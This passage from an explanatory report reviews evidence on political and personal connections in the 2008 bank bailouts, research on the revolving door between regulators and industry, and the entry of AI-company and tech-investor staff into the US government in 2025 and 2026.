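| A competent secretary would help the weakest firms most | Adjust for how far shares fell after Lehman, whether firms took deposits and whether they already had TARP money | Similar gains, but somewhat weaker after ten days |
| Connected firms owned more troubled securities | Adjust for holdings, using data on 196 banks | Gains remained |
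| Investors expected help for the largest firms | Leave out 17 firms that later took part in the stress tests | Gains remained in all but one test |
| Geithner had met firms because they were in trouble | Count only meetings in 2007 | Gains remained through Monday, but were not clear after ten days |
| Connected firms were recovering from earlier losses | Check returns over the previous ten days | Small losses, mostly within the range of chance |
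| Connected firms gained from any rescue | Repeat the test for Bear Stearns, AIG and the October 2008 bank program | No significant gains |

Together, these tests make it unlikely that investors were reacting only to the choice of a capable secretary. They are weaker evidence that Geithner himself mattered. Many of the firms with ties to Geithner also had ties to Lawrence Summers, and Obama announced on the same Monday that Summers would run the National Economic Council. When Acemoglu and colleagues accounted for ties to Summers and three other candidates for Treasury secretary, the effect of knowing Geithner remained, but the estimate became less precise. Investors may have valued access to a wider group of former Clinton officials.

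### A small circle in a crisis

Acemoglu and colleagues do not think investors expected corruption. Even unsympathetic books about Geithner's Treasury contain no hint of it, and he could have taken a highly paid private job much earlier if he had wanted money.

The study gives more weight to the idea that years among bankers had led Geithner to see the crisis as they did. The New York Times' *Geithner, as Member and Overseer, Forged Ties to Finance Club* found that his decisions often matched what the industry wanted. But sharing the bankers' view would have led him to benefit Wall Street as a whole, and the study found that firms connected to Geithner gained more than unconnected firms of similar size.

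Acemoglu and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that an official in a crisis turns to people he already knows and trusts for advice, and hires some of them. This resembles the concern about Paulson's calls to Goldman. Geithner had already relied on people he knew at the New York Fed, for example in his frequent calls with Jester. The people an official consults may give honest advice, but their own interests probably affect what they believe. Congress and the press normally have time to challenge that advice, but in an emergency they often learn about a decision after officials have made it.

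If this is right, a connection should be worth less when there is no crisis. Goldman's shares fell slightly more than the market when President Bush nominated Paulson in 2006, during an economic boom. This fits the theory, but it is evidence from only one company on one day.

### Did connected firms actually benefit?

A rise in share prices reflects what investors expected, and they could have been wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues point to decisions that left room for favoritism. Citigroup, Bank of America, PNC and Wells Fargo negotiated over their stress test results, and the Federal Reserve lowered some of the capital requirements it had planned. Neil Barofsky, the TARP inspector general, later wrote that the asset plan "had been designed by Wall Street, for Wall Street", with ideas from BlackRock, PIMCO and the Trust Company of the West.

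These examples show that firms had access and opportunities to bargain, but not that firms close to Geithner got better terms than others would have. Citigroup's shares even fell in February 2009 when the Treasury announced new help for the bank, presumably because investors had hoped for more. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in a summary on VoxEU, an economics website, that their study did not suggest anything improper or illegal and that researchers still needed to establish which firms had received which advantages.

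### Political ties and the bank program

The evidence is better on who received money from the Capital Purchase Program, although it concerns political ties in general and not ties to Geithner. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *The politics of government investment*, compared banks that the government approved with those it did not. The Treasury did not publish a list of applicants, so they searched company filings and press releases and called some banks.

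They identified 424 publicly traded banks that had applied, of which 337 won approval. They excluded the eight large institutions in the first round, including Citigroup and Goldman, because the government would probably have supported those anyway. They then adjusted for each bank's size and financial health and found that political ties went with a higher chance of approval:

| Political tie | Increase in chance of approval |
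|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a bank regulator | 9.1 percentage points |
| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance committee | 6.3 points |
| Higher lobbying spending for the bank's size | 7.6 points |
| Higher campaign contributions for the bank's size | 5.0 points |

The last two figures are for an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much banks typically differ.

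Duchin and Sosyura give the example of OneUnited, a Boston bank that regulators had ordered to stop poor lending practices. It received about $12 million in December 2008 and then missed all its dividend payments to the Treasury in 2009 and 2010. Representative Barney Frank of Massachusetts, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged putting a provision into the TARP law to help OneUnited and recommending the bank to regulators.

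The recipient banks with the most political ties went on to do worse than those with the fewest. Their quarterly stock returns, compared with the market, were 1.4 percentage points lower, although the two groups had performed similarly before the program. This is evidence against the harmless explanation that connections mainly helped officials find sound banks, for example because a director who used to be a regulator knew how to explain a bank's finances.

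Regulators judged applicants partly on confidential ratings, so Duchin and Sosyura had to estimate each bank's health from public data. Connected banks might have been stronger or weaker in ways only regulators could see. To check this, Duchin and Sosyura looked at banks that had a connected director in 2006 and 2007 but not during the program. Those banks had little or no advantage, which suggests that current ties mattered more than some lasting quality of the banks.

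Later research mostly supports this. *Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* also found that politically active firms were more likely to receive TARP money. But Vukovic (2021), in *The politics of bailouts*, argued that such studies could not prove that political influence was the cause. Banks that took more risks might have both lobbied more and needed more help.

Vukovic therefore compared banks connected to candidates who narrowly won in November 2008 with banks connected to candidates who narrowly lost. Races decided by less than 1 percent of the vote are nearly random, so the two groups of banks should otherwise be similar. He found that banks connected to narrow winners received about 13 percent more bailout money. This is stronger evidence that influence mattered, though it covers only firms that received money and had ties to candidates in close races.

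The researchers disagree more about the effects of the money. Li (2013) confirmed that political and regulatory ties helped banks get TARP capital, but found that the capital still led them to lend significantly more. An earlier paper by Duchin and Sosyura found that it had little effect on how much banks lent and led them to take more risks.

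## The revolving door after the crisis

The people who ran the bailout eventually needed other jobs, and financial firms were among the employers that valued their experience most. Critics argued that the prospect of such jobs, or years spent among bankers, made officials too lenient with Wall Street. Economists have since tested this with payroll records, court files and online CVs. Their results conflict, partly because they studied different groups of people.

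### Where the recruits went

Some of the best-known recruits went into finance, some stayed in public service, and several did both.

| Person | Role in the bailout | Later work in finance | Later public posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Kashkari | First head of the TARP office | Managing director at PIMCO from late 2009 | President of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis from 2016 |
| Timothy Geithner | Treasury secretary until 2013 | President of Warburg Pincus, a private equity firm, from 2014 | – |
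| Timothy Massad | Head of the TARP office from 2010 | – | Chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, 2014–2017 |
| Phillip Swagel | Treasury economist | – | Director of the Congressional Budget Office from 2019 |
| Ron Bloom | Car rescue | Lazard, then Brookfield | Postal Service board, 2019–2021 |
| Brian Deese | Car rescue | BlackRock from 2017 | Director of the National Economic Council, 2021–2023 |

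According to National Mortgage News, Kashkari first moved to a cabin in California, reportedly to "detox" from Washington. He then worked for PIMCO before running for governor of California in 2014 and losing. PIMCO had managed one of the New York Fed's emergency programs, but the New York Fed had chosen the firm, not Kashkari's office. A job at a bailout contractor is weak evidence of a favor unless the official had some say over the contract.

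CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarizes research by the law professor Asaf Eckstein and two students, who found that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers of S&P 500 companies, or 7.7 percent, had worked in government. Of these, 65 came from the Federal Reserve, 21 from the Treasury and 13 from the SEC. More than a third of the 495 had joined their companies within two years of leaving government. But only 128 had stayed in the sector they worked on as officials, so most probably had little chance to do their future employer a favor.

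### Three different complaints

Economists call a regulator "captured" when it serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Critics of the revolving door describe three ways this could happen, and each would need a different remedy.

In the simplest case, an official goes easy on a company in the hope of a job there. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) gives the example of Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official who went to jail for inflating the price of an aircraft lease from Boeing, her future employer. Usually nobody has to make an explicit offer. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that a company may prefer a future job to a secret bribe because everyone can see the job. When a company hires a lenient regulator, the regulators still in office learn that it rewards leniency.

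Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, treats the possible job as a financial option:

payoff = max(αV − K, 0)

V is the value of the company, α is the share of that value the regulator would be paid to work there, and K is the regulator's current pay. Suppose K is $200,000 and α is 0.01 percent. If the company is worth $1.5 billion, the job pays $150,000 and the regulator stays in government. If the company is worth $5 billion, the job pays $500,000 and the regulator gains $300,000 by leaving. The regulator has a reason to let the company take risks, because he or she shares in its success but loses nothing if it fails. This is a theory about incentives, and Charles-Cadogan does not claim that all regulators act on them.

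Another complaint is that officials sell their knowledge and contacts after they leave, even if they did their government jobs honestly. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes how former SEC employees routinely help companies try to influence the agency's rules, counter its investigations, soften its penalties and win exemptions from the law. For example, Peter Bresnan, a deputy director of enforcement at the SEC, left for a law firm in December 2007. Less than two years later, he told the SEC that he was representing a client in the agency's case against Bank of America.

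The last complaint is that officials come to see the world as bankers do. Simon Johnson, who co-wrote the study of Geithner's connections, and the law professor James Kwak made this argument in their book *13 Bankers*, and Kwak developed it in a chapter called *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. In a blog post about the chapter, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) explained that cultural capture can have the same results as ordinary capture without any actual corruption. Officials may think of bankers as their peers, admire their success and hear their arguments more often than anyone else's.

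This complaint fits the bailout better than the other two. Paulson and Geithner relied on people they knew in finance and offered terms that were generous to banks in general. Barofsky similarly complained that Wall Street had designed the asset plan for itself.

But cultural capture is hard to prove because, as Kwak admitted, it is difficult to distinguish from ideology. An official might support a bank rescue because they are friends with bankers, or because they believed long before meeting any that bank failures cause depressions. Kwak later told ProMarket, an economics website, that he thought cultural capture had become less common.

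Carmen Segarra's account of her time at the New York Fed shows how such a culture might work. According to *How Wall Street defies regulation* (Tully 2014), the New York Fed hired her in late 2011 to help make its examiners less deferential. She secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings and conversations. Her colleagues suspected that a Goldman deal would make the Spanish bank Santander look healthier than it was. They discussed their objections at length but did little about them. The New York Fed fired Segarra after seven months. It "categorically rejects" her allegations about its supervision, and Goldman pointed out that she had applied to work there three times without success.

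Segarra had spent 13 years in compliance, mostly making sure banks followed the rules. If her account is right, she was tougher than the regulators around her, even though she came from the industry. The kind of work a recruit did in the industry may therefore matter more than whether the recruit worked there.

### Evidence that tough regulators get good jobs

The prospect of a private-sector job could also make regulators stricter. A bank or law firm may want someone who knows the rules thoroughly, and a regulator can show that knowledge by enforcing them well.

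Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested whether bank regulators earn private-sector jobs through leniency or expertise. They used about 34,000 CVs that current and former regulators had posted on a professional networking site. If leniency earned regulators these jobs, fewer should leave for the private sector when enforcement is strict, whereas more should leave if expertise did. Lucca and colleagues compared moves into and out of regulatory jobs with severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, across states and years. More people left when enforcement was strict, and even more joined.

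This is only indirect evidence against widespread trading of favors, because the study shows when regulators moved but not how each one had treated a future employer. Lucca and colleagues also warn that regulators who profit from expertise might prefer overly complicated rules. Lucca worked for the New York Fed, one of the regulators in the sample.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, which a journal published the next year, came closer to individual decisions. They followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

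SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Cases handled by lawyers who later joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work ended in 28 percent higher damages than those handled by lawyers who joined a typical firm. They were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to include charges against the chief executive. Some results pointed the other way. For example, lawyers who joined firms with many former SEC employees had been more lenient by some measures.

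Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, cited an academic study of this kind when he defended the revolving door. POGO replied in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that the effects may be too subtle for such methods to detect. The study has a large gap because the SEC does not publish information about people it investigated but never charged. An SEC lawyer who fought hard in court could still have dropped a case against a future client. deHaan and colleagues looked for signs of this in cases with heavy press coverage, where dropping charges would be difficult, and found none.

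*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines financial firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. It finds that a firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry on the day it announced the hire. In the next quarter, the firm-specific volatility of its share price fell by about 7.5 percent of the average level. Firms also reduced their debt relative to their assets. None of this happened when they hired someone from an agency that did not regulate them.

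These results suggest that firms hired regulators to manage risk, because a firm that had bought protection from its regulator would have less reason to become safer. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. But they could see only public penalties, and bank supervisors do much of their work in private.

The most favorable results concern the heads of agencies. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) studied the leaders of 50 federal agencies from 2000 to 2022. About 69 percent had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64 percent went there afterward. Agencies led by people who moved between the sectors took 53 percent more enforcement actions a year and imposed penalties almost six times as large. These agencies also wrote more complex rules, which could make a former leader's advice more valuable.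 The gap in penalties is so large that a few huge cases may explain much of it.

### Evidence that outside jobs make regulators lenient

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies regulators while they are still in office, using payroll records for 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021. The one-year lobbying ban in section 207 applies once base pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021), so an official who wants to keep a private career open has a reason to stay just below it.

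In 33 agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC, unusually many employees earned just under the limit. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of regulators in such agencies responded to the incentive to stay below it, giving up about $6,400 in pay. People just below the limit were also more likely to leave government and become lobbyists. SEC staff were exempt from the restriction until 2013, and their salaries began to cluster below the limit only after the exemption ended, which suggests that the restriction caused the clustering.

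This shows that regulators care about outside jobs, but not that they do favors to get them. To test for favors, Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC lawyers above and below the limit. After the restriction reached the SEC, lawyers above the limit had worse outside prospects, and their enforcement actions increased relative to those of lawyers below it. If private employers mainly rewarded toughness, the lawyers above the limit should have become less active.

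Kalmenovitz and colleagues counted SEC enforcement actions, while deHaan and colleagues measured the results of cases the agency had already brought, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. A lawyer hoping for a private job might bring fewer cases and win more from each, which would impress a law firm without upsetting as many of its clients. Neither study tested this explanation.

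Other evidence of leniency comes from people who make decisions about one company at a time. Emery and Faccio cite research showing that patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. They also cite a study of credit rating analysts. *The job rating game* (Kempf 2020) found that investment banks in general more often hired analysts whose ratings had been accurate, but that an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank was more likely to get a job there.

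The best evidence on access comes from Emery and Faccio, who traced the careers of 420,153 people in senior positions at 12,869 companies. In the years after a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been well before the appointment. The company was also more than twice as likely to renegotiate its contracts, and the price increases it won were 24 percent larger. This happened mainly with simple contracts, which should need fewer changes. Taxpayers paid more, although the former officials may have helped their companies understand what the agency wanted.

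### People who come from the industry

Most of this research is about where regulators work after they leave. Fewer studies have looked at where they worked before, which was the main complaint about Paulson's and Geithner's advisers.

The most direct evidence comes from a study of more than 250 SEC accountants over 14 years by Matthew Kubic, Rui Silva and Sara Toynbee. The accountants reviewed companies' financial statements, and many had previously worked for the large firms that audit those companies. According to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, review teams with no former employees of a company's auditor found errors 32 percent of the time. Teams with at least one found errors only 16 to 19 percent of the time and asked fewer questions.

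The reviewers checked the accounts of their old employer's clients, not those of the employer itself. Toynbee stresses in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that they had no financial stake in the outcome. This makes the study unusually good evidence for a shared outlook, because a bribe or a job offer is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers may trust work done by methods they learned themselves. The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then faded.

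A 2023 study cited by Charles-Cadogan found a similar pattern in Europe. Before the European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest banks, banks had lower capital and grew faster when former finance executives sat on their supervisors' boards.

But industry experience doesn't always make officials more lenient. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not, although they had data on only 195 lawyer-case pairings. Lawyers may differ from auditors because they are used to arguing against whichever side they worked for last.

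The SEC's lawyers also tend to come from one side of their profession. ProMarket published research showing that almost none of the enforcement lawyers it identified had moved to or from firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. Hiring from both sides would keep the expertise while exposing the agency to different views.

### Do cooling-off periods work?

Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. The existing one-year ban let Khuzami advise clients of his new law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, behind the scenes.

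Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their estimates to simulate changes to the one-year ban. Extending it to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. The effects are small partly because employees can avoid the ban by keeping their pay below the limit, and a longer ban would give more of them a reason to do so.

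These simulations cover small changes to a rule with a large loophole, so they provide little evidence about a ban that nobody could avoid. Stricter rules seem to have worked for state insurance commissioners. After their terms, 38 percent of commissioners went into the insurance industry, and research cited by Emery and Faccio found that oversight was stricter in states whose laws limited such moves.

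Emery and Faccio's work on contracts also suggests that a real two-year break could help. They found no increase in contracts after companies appointed people who had left government more than two years earlier, presumably because those people's knowledge and contacts were out of date. To help, the break would have to cover advice as well as direct contact with the agency.

A complete ban could make it harder to hire good people. Lucca and colleagues found that the best-educated regulators already left soonest. Of those who started in 1988, 88 percent stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports their warning that limits on changing jobs could make this problem worse. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest a more selective rule that would allow or forbid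 a job depending on what the regulator had reported about the company. A regulator who had found serious problems there could accept a job, because such a report is unlikely to have been a favor to the company.

None of these rules would affect the shared outlook that recruits bring with them. Addressing that would require a cooling-off period at the start of the job. The SEC seems to have an informal one. Its reviewers had only a 3 percent chance of getting a company audited by their old firm in their first year, but a 25 percent chance in their second. Since the effect lasts three to five years, one year is too short. Agencies could also assign someone to argue against the prevailing view, without turning anyone away.

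### Why crisis recruits are different

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who regulated an industry for years in normal conditions. Duchin and Wang left out acting agency heads who served less than six months, because they probably have different incentives. Rattner ran the car rescue for about five months, and Wilson planned to stay at the Treasury for about as long.

Research on ambitious regulators is weak evidence about Wilson and Jester, whether it finds that ambition makes regulators stricter or more lenient. A young SEC lawyer can build a reputation for toughness over many cases, but Wilson and Jester already had long careers at Goldman, so potential employers knew what they could do. They had less need to impress anyone by being strict with banks, and probably less need to win a job by being lenient.

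The SEC accountants are a closer comparison because they had recently come from the industry. If their blind spots lasted three to five years, the same problem could have affected a Treasury recruit throughout a short appointment. But the accountants were looking for errors in work their former colleagues had already done, while the Treasury needed people who could design a new rescue in ten days.

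A long cooling-off period on entry would also have kept out many of the people the Treasury wanted. Jester had left Goldman three years before he joined the Treasury, so a five-year rule, like the American Accounting Association's for reviewing work from a person's former institution, would have kept him out of the decisions about AIG's payments to Goldman. But a ban on all work affecting a former employer would also have stopped him from helping to design the bank program. The Treasury could have avoided this by barring him only from decisions about particular companies.

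## AI company staff in the US government in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, people from AI companies and the firms that invest in them entered the US government by several of the routes that bankers had used in 2008. The Commerce Department chose a researcher to run its AI testing office, but the researcher lasted four days, according to the most detailed account. The White House took on an investor as a temporary adviser, who stayed for more than a year. The Army made seven technology executives part-time officers.

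### The office that tests AI models

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Joe Biden, to evaluate the most advanced AI models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Donald Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

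The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, describes CAISSI in *Careers at CAISSI* as a research unit that reports to NIST's director. AI companies choose whether to let CAISSI test their models before release. Sharon Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) reports that CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models not yet public.

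The center is small for this job. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. An appropriations bill offered the same amount in 2024, when the center was new. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considers the center underfunded, and OpenAI, whose models the center would test, has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

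CAISSI has offices in Washington and San Francisco. Its six teams cover the security of AI agents, the use of AI in real workplaces, chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks, the abilities of the newest models, and partnerships with companies. NIST calls the teams small but gives no headcount. None of them was hiring on 30 September 2026.

The office has also lost staff to the industry. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left shortly after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and joined Anthropic, another leading AI company. Anthropic hired several former Biden officials, which Sharon Goldman thinks may have contributed to the company's bad relations with Trump's technology advisers. Those relations mattered in 2026, when the Commerce Department tried to bring in someone from Anthropic.

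### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before the department chose him to run CAISI in April 2026. The fullest account of his removal comes from the Washington Post, which cited anonymous sources. As quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), the Post reported that Burns started on Monday (20 April) and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, adds that Burns was asked to resign and that the White House had only just realized where he used to work.

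Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a milder version that Thursday. She wrote that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article first said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction withdrew that statement, leaving open whether he might stay in another job.

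The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because a director in his first week can be both at work and still onboarding. They differ mainly on who made the decision, which the Commerce Department presented as its own and the Post's sources blamed on the White House. Sharon Goldman reports that unnamed administration officials said nobody had told them about the appointment, which fits the Post's version better. The Commerce Department probably chose Burns without clearing it with the White House, which then overruled the choice. Later reports, including AP's, describe him as dismissed, so he most likely left the center altogether.

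These accounts contain no claim that Burns broke a conflict-of-interest rule. The ordinary rules could have dealt with his background, but they would normally have kept him out of matters involving Anthropic for a year. That would have excluded the director from some of the center's most important work, because Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and worried officials more than any other model that spring.

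But the White House reportedly objected to Anthropic itself. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". The government turned away Burns, a researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, even though, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites, the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos Preview model. Selling shares or accepting a recusal would not have helped Burns, because the objection was to where he had worked.

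### CAISI after Burns

Fall ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. He resigned as the center's director in July 2026 after about three months, as Mitchell (2026) first reported in *SCOOP*. The administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting head, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

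Choosing someone without ties to an AI company had therefore not given CAISI stable leadership. The office had also lost some of its standing in Washington. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a program launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies. CAISI still did technical work that mattered to the companies. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted the restrictions two to three weeks later. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

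In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time that Burns arrived and left.

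Two former officials told AP in November that the center's staff were already reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but outsiders would struggle to detect interference now, because the center has stopped publishing its safety evaluations. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

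### David Sacks's 130 days

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, had far more influence than anyone at CAISI. Trump announced in December 2024 that Sacks would be his adviser, or "czar", on AI and cryptocurrency. He served as a special government employee, which let him keep working in business. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reports that Sacks left the post in March 2026 because he had used up the 130 days that this status allows, spread over about 14 months, or roughly two days a week.

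The conflict-of-interest law applied to Sacks in full, and his firm, Craft Ventures, invested in the kinds of companies his advice could affect. The White House gave him waivers for cryptocurrency and AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, from March 2025, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of investments related to digital assets. He kept many of his technology investments, and in November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman replied that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money.

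Recusal would have been a difficult alternative to the waivers, because Sacks could hardly have advised on AI policy while staying out of everything that affected hundreds of AI companies. The number of companies doesn't show that his investments were too large for a waiver, since 449 tiny stakes could be worth less than one large one. The waivers at least put the government's reasoning in writing, where critics could dispute it.

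After leaving the post, Sacks became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta. Members of such councils usually serve as special government employees too, but they can get waivers under the looser test for advisory committees. If that applies here, Sacks moved to a post with less day-to-day responsibility and an easier conflict-of-interest standard. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported in October that Sacks was still advising Trump on AI, as was Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

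AP points out that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a fellow investor who was Trump's senior AI policy adviser until earlier in 2026, were experts in technology investing, not in testing AI models. An investor can judge which companies are likely to succeed and how a rule would affect them, but judging whether a model is safe to release takes the skills of CAISI's staff.

Sacks has not always supported what AI companies ask for. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. He has also argued against using regulation to protect American AI companies from foreign competitors. These positions don't rule out a conflict of interest, since an investor's interests can differ from those of the largest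 companies.

### Executives in uniform and the US Tech Force

In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, whose members serve part-time in the Army Reserve as senior advisers without leaving their companies. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they work on particular projects to help the service adopt technology quickly. The Army commissioned four executives in June 2025 and three more on 10 June 2026, all as lieutenant colonels. The table gives their positions as described that month in Stan's *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (2026).

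| Officer | Commissioned | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | 2025 | Chief technology officer of Palantir, a data analysis company |
| Andrew Bosworth | 2025 | Chief technology officer of Meta |
| Kevin Weil | 2025 | Former chief product officer of OpenAI |
| Bob McGrew | 2025 | Adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up |
| Dane Knecht | 2026 | Chief technology officer of Cloudflare, an internet security company |
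| Sam Pullara | 2026 | Chief technology officer of Sutter Hill Ventures, an investment firm |
| Serkan Piantino | 2026 | Co-founder of Facebook's AI research group and a former Reddit executive |

The second group arrived after the Army cut about a year from its process for commissioning civilians directly, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reports that the Navy plans to do something similar.

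Ethics groups worry because some of the officers' companies hold large defense contracts. Federal law treats a reserve officer on active duty solely for training as a special government employee, so section 208 applies. The officers can keep their shares, but Sankar, for example, could not lawfully help the Army decide whether to renew a Palantir contract. Even if he sold all his shares, that restriction would apply while he still worked for the company.

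The law is much weaker where these officers are likely to be most useful. General advice on how the Army should use AI is probably too broad to count as a particular matter, even if a company like Palantir would profit from it. An officer could recommend more spending on the kind of software his company sells, then stay out of the decision on the supplier. The Army needs this advice from people who know the technology, so the practical safeguard is to also ask someone without a stake in the outcome.

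The US Tech Force recruits less senior people for full-time work. The Office of Personnel Management launched it in December 2025 to bring in about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. Technology companies can also lend managers, who take leave from their jobs. These recruits become ordinary federal employees, so their companies cannot top up their government salaries, and section 208 covers any shares they keep. A manager on leave with a right to return probably still counts as the company's employee, so one lent by a cloud computing firm would have to stay out of decisions about that firm's contracts.

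### Advisers who came through think tanks

An older dispute is about money that reached advisers in the Biden White House less directly. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records from a freedom of information request to describe how Ben Buchanan was hired. Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He brought in Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to work on AI policy under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

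Critics focus on who funded the think tank, CSET. It received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its money. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of Open Philanthropy's funds. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep export controls in place.

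Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained to federal agencies in 2024 about the use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to recruit AI advisers. He claimed that large AI companies were using such advisers to influence policy "from the inside" and weaken their competitors. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the act to bring academics with technical knowledge into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

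The evidence for Cruz's claim is thin. Taxpayers, not Moskovitz, paid Buchanan for his government work. Anthropic was a new company when Buchanan joined, and its support for export controls in 2025 does not show that it asked for them in 2021. People can also favor limits on chip exports because they worry about China, and donors often fund researchers who already agree with them.

But the case exposes a gap in the conflict rules. Section 208 would have counted Georgetown's financial interests as Buchanan's while he remained its employee, but not the investments of a donor who provided nearly all the money for the center he might return to. A disclosure rule could cover major donors without excluding academics, most of whom work at institutions that depend on gifts. In 2025 Moskovitz tried to reduce the appearance of a conflict on his side by transferring his stake in Anthropic, reportedly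 worth about $500 million by then, to his charity.

### The Super Intelligence Force

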